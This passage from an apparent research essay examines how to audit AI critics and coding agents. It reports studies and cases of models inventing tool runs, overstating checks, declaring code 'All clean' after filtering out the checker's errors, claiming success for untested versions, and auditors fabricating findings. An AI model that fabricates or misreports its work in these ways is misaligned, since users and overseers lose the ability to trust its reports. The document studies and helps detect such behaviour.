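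The researchers also looked at cases where a label left the verdict unchanged, and measured how far the explanation moved. They turned each explanation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and calculated

drift = (1 − cosine similarity) / 2,

which is 0 for identical explanations and 1 for opposite ones. They report an average drift of 0.75 to 0.81 and conclude that the judges substantially rewrote their explanations. Taken literally, a drift of 0.78 means a similarity of −0.56, so two explanations of the same verdict would have to be nearly opposite in meaning, which is implausible. The figure may instead be the share of explanations that changed by more than a set amount, which the paper also defines.

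The new explanations didn't clearly lean towards the labels either. On a scale where 0.5 is neutral, the judge with the strongest lean scored about 0.43. The drift figures from the padding experiment are more believable: 0.14 to 0.18 for the direct format, 0.22 to 0.28 for the four criteria and 0.08 to 0.11 for locked evidence. So the reasons given for an unchanged verdict varied with irrelevant features, and locking the evidence reduced this variation, but some of it may be only in the wording.

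Tapwal and colleagues give no confidence intervals and didn't measure the cost of the extra turns. They describe insensitivity to labels as necessary but not sufficient for a reliable explanation. Locked evidence is likewise necessary but not sufficient to show that a critic performed a check. The lock guarantees that the quotations came before the stated verdict, and a text search can confirm they are genuine. But the critic's activations may already favour a verdict before it writes its first note, and it could then choose quotations to suit that verdict. An auditor could test for this by planting an error in a passage the critic usually quotes and seeing whether the verdict changes.

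### Comparing claims with records

Some checks leave evidence outside the critique. If a critic writes "I ran the tests and they passed", a log of its commands can show whether it ran them. No such log exists for a check like "step 4 follows from step 3", which the critic does internally.

Models sometimes invent tool use. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) describes a keyword search for answers that reported the result of a computer run. The search flagged 26 answers, and two experts confirmed that ten described runs that had never happened. A keyword search misses claims in unexpected wording, so ten is a minimum. Research & Development World quotes OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 as acknowledging "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results".

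Tone doesn't help a reader find invented claims. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) documents a session in which Claude Fable 5 presented accurate tables of results and three invented claims, including one about what a program did, with equal confidence. Claude admitted the inventions only after the user challenged it.

The way a tool fails affects how often models invent results. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and Paturi (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, gave models 1,024 tasks in which a tool always returned unusable data. When the tool reported an error, the models never responded dishonestly. When it reported "ok" but returned, for example, empty or corrupted data, the rate of dishonest responses reached 45.3%. These responses either stated a value that the data couldn't support or declined with a made-up excuse. Sethi and colleagues think the main problem is that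 the instructions don't name failure as a possible outcome. A simple precaution would be to let a critic mark each item "could not check" as well as "correct" or "incorrect".

The software that runs a model is sometimes partly responsible for invented tool use. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) reports rates of invented tool use from 0% to 42.5% across 13 models, among runs that had failed in a particular way. In 462 of 469 such runs by proprietary models in which no tool ran, a single output contained both a tool request and the final answer. The software accepted the answer and ended the run before the tool could start, so the answer presented a predicted result as an actual one.

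Inventing a check seems to be less common than overstating what a real check established. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared 435 reports by coding agents with the records of their work and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of the reports. They also sorted 339 claims from other conversations, where a user had objected and the agent had then admitted the problem. Of these claims, 69% overstated what the work had achieved, while only 4% misreported whether or when the agent had done something, or what a particular action had changed. These shares may partly reflect what users notice, since a feature that doesn't work is more obvious than a test that never ran.

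A log can show that an agent ran a check, but an auditor also has to ask whether the check could have supported the agent's claim. In one case, an agent tested a plug-in against a simulated version of its host program. The test passed in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that the plug-in would start without hanging, but it hung when the user tried it with the real program. In another case, an agent filtered a code checker's output so that it saw only the line giving the number of files checked, then reported "All clean". The checker can print that line even when it finds errors, and a later run did find one.

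Other studies are consistent with this. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) reports that Claude Code and Codex ran the test suite before their final message in all 288 steps where the author could read their tool calls, but the study as a whole still confirmed 13 cases of agents claiming too much. In *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), agents marked their work as verified without a relevant check after their last change in 22 of 510 runs under one condition and 32 of 510 under another. These rates are much lower than 37%, mainly because they cover only one kind of claim, and an AI assistant rather than a person reviewed the doubtful cases. *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation* (2026) found that four of ten reported fixes failed a mechanical re-check, but ten is too few to give a reliable rate.

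A log also needs to show which version the agent checked. *AgentSWE* (2026) describes a case where GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its finished program produced the required output, but the final file differed from every version it had run. In that part of the study, all nine unsupported reports were claims of success. None of the 21 reports of failure or partial completion conflicted with the records. If critics behave similarly, "I could not verify step 4" deserves more trust than "step 4 verified".

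Logs of long tasks are hard to read, so Sun, Yan and colleagues built a tool that organises them. It works without any model calls, so it can't invent events:

1. The software splits the log into pieces, each with an identifier and a link to its source. It keeps every tool call together with its result.
2. It groups the pieces into behaviours, each consisting of a user's request, the agent's action and the agent's response.
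3. It groups related behaviours by task and links the groups where the log explicitly connects them.
4. A model reads the organised log and reports decisions that the user should verify, with the supporting evidence.

Sun, Yan and colleagues tested this with eight models on 100 real programming sessions, hiding the later message in which the user had objected to something. The tool improved 22 of 24 scores for how well the models identified the decision and its evidence. One of Claude Sonnet 5's evidence scores rose from 0.48 to 0.60. But no model scored above 0.61 on any of the three measures, so an auditor is likely to miss a lot even with well-organised logs. The models were also looking for decisions that deserve a second look, which is a different task from testing whether a stated check took place.

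### Using a model as the auditor

People rarely have time to compare every claim with a log, so another model usually has to do it. When Yang and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?", it found 60% of the unfaithful claims, and 79% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. They then built a detector with the same model, which went through the report claim by claim using their list of typical problems. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The researchers scored both against their own annotations, which probably favoured the detector built around their categories. Still, a gain this large suggests that an auditor should get specific instructions rather than a general request to look for problems.

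*C2-Faith* measured which errors model judges miss in mathematical reasoning. Mittal and Arike (2026) took 450 solutions whose steps people had all marked correct, and replaced one middle step in each with a plausible but illogical version. Three judges then looked for the error, either by assessing one step given the steps before it or by searching the whole solution. The judges also checked the original solutions, which gives their false alarm rates.

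| Judge | One step: faulty flagged | One step: sound flagged | Whole solution: faulty flagged | Whole solution: sound flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 83% | 11% | 89% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 95% | 30% | 88% | 49% |
| o4-mini | 92% | 10% | 94% | 40% |

The judges raised far more false alarms when they read the whole solution. If only one solution in ten contained an error, about 85% of GPT-4.1's alarms on whole solutions would be false. The judges also named the right step in only 56% to 68% of faulty solutions, and when wrong, they tended to name a step that was too early. The instructions for the two tasks differed, so length may not explain all of the increase. All three judges are now old models.

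Mittal and Arike then deleted steps instead of changing them, and asked the judges to rate how complete the reasoning was from 0 to 4. With 70% of the middle steps missing, the average ratings were still 2.9 to 3.3. The reference ratings averaged 2.2, but they came from GPT-4.1 rather than from people. GPT-4.1 had seen the deleted steps. The judges probably gave high ratings because the remaining text still read smoothly. A model auditor could make the same mistake with a long critique that never mentions step 4.

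Giving the auditor more to read can also make it invent problems. *When Auditors Fabricate* (2026) describes a test in which researchers planted absurd statements in real academic documents and asked a model to find them. When given more documents than it could process, the model made up plausible absurdities instead of saying it couldn't finish. An auditor therefore needs clean documents as controls, as a critic does, and probably small batches.

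### Cost and length

| Test | What it can establish | Main cost | Effect of a longer critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the check | Whether the checked item is sound | One check per claim, almost free if a program can do it | More claims to repeat |
| Plant an error | Whether the verdict depends on the item | About 100 critiques per claim, plus writing the errors | More claims to test, and each critique costs more |
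| Lock quoted evidence | Whether the quotations are real and came before the verdict | A few extra turns per critique | More quotations, which a text search can confirm cheaply |
| Compare with a log | Whether a tool ran, and on which version | Keeping the log and matching claims to it | More claims to match, but only those about tools |

Planting errors is the only one of these tests that measures whether the critic performed a check in the sense used here, but it also takes the most work. The invented audit needed 200 critiques to test two claims, not counting the follow-up questions. At that rate, testing a critique that claims 30 checks would take 3,000. Using the same 50 clean proofs for every claim would reduce the total to 50 + 30 × 50 = 1,550. Testing ten randomly chosen claims this way would take 550, but would give only a rough estimate. If four of the ten were empty, the true share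 of empty claims among all such claims could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 74%.

A longer critique is easier to audit when the extra text contains specific claims that can be tested. "I reviewed the proof carefully" gives an auditor nothing to test. "Both n − 1 and n + 1 are even, so their product is a multiple of 4" identifies a particular inference, so the auditor knows where to plant an error. Quotations and exact commands also help, because the auditor can look them up. Padding adds nothing to test, but it raises the cost of every run and gives a model auditor more to read.

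An audit has to use full-length critiques, even though shorter ones would cost less. If writing out the steps helps the critic reach its verdict, asking for a shorter critique could change which checks it performs, and the results wouldn't apply to the long critiques that people read.
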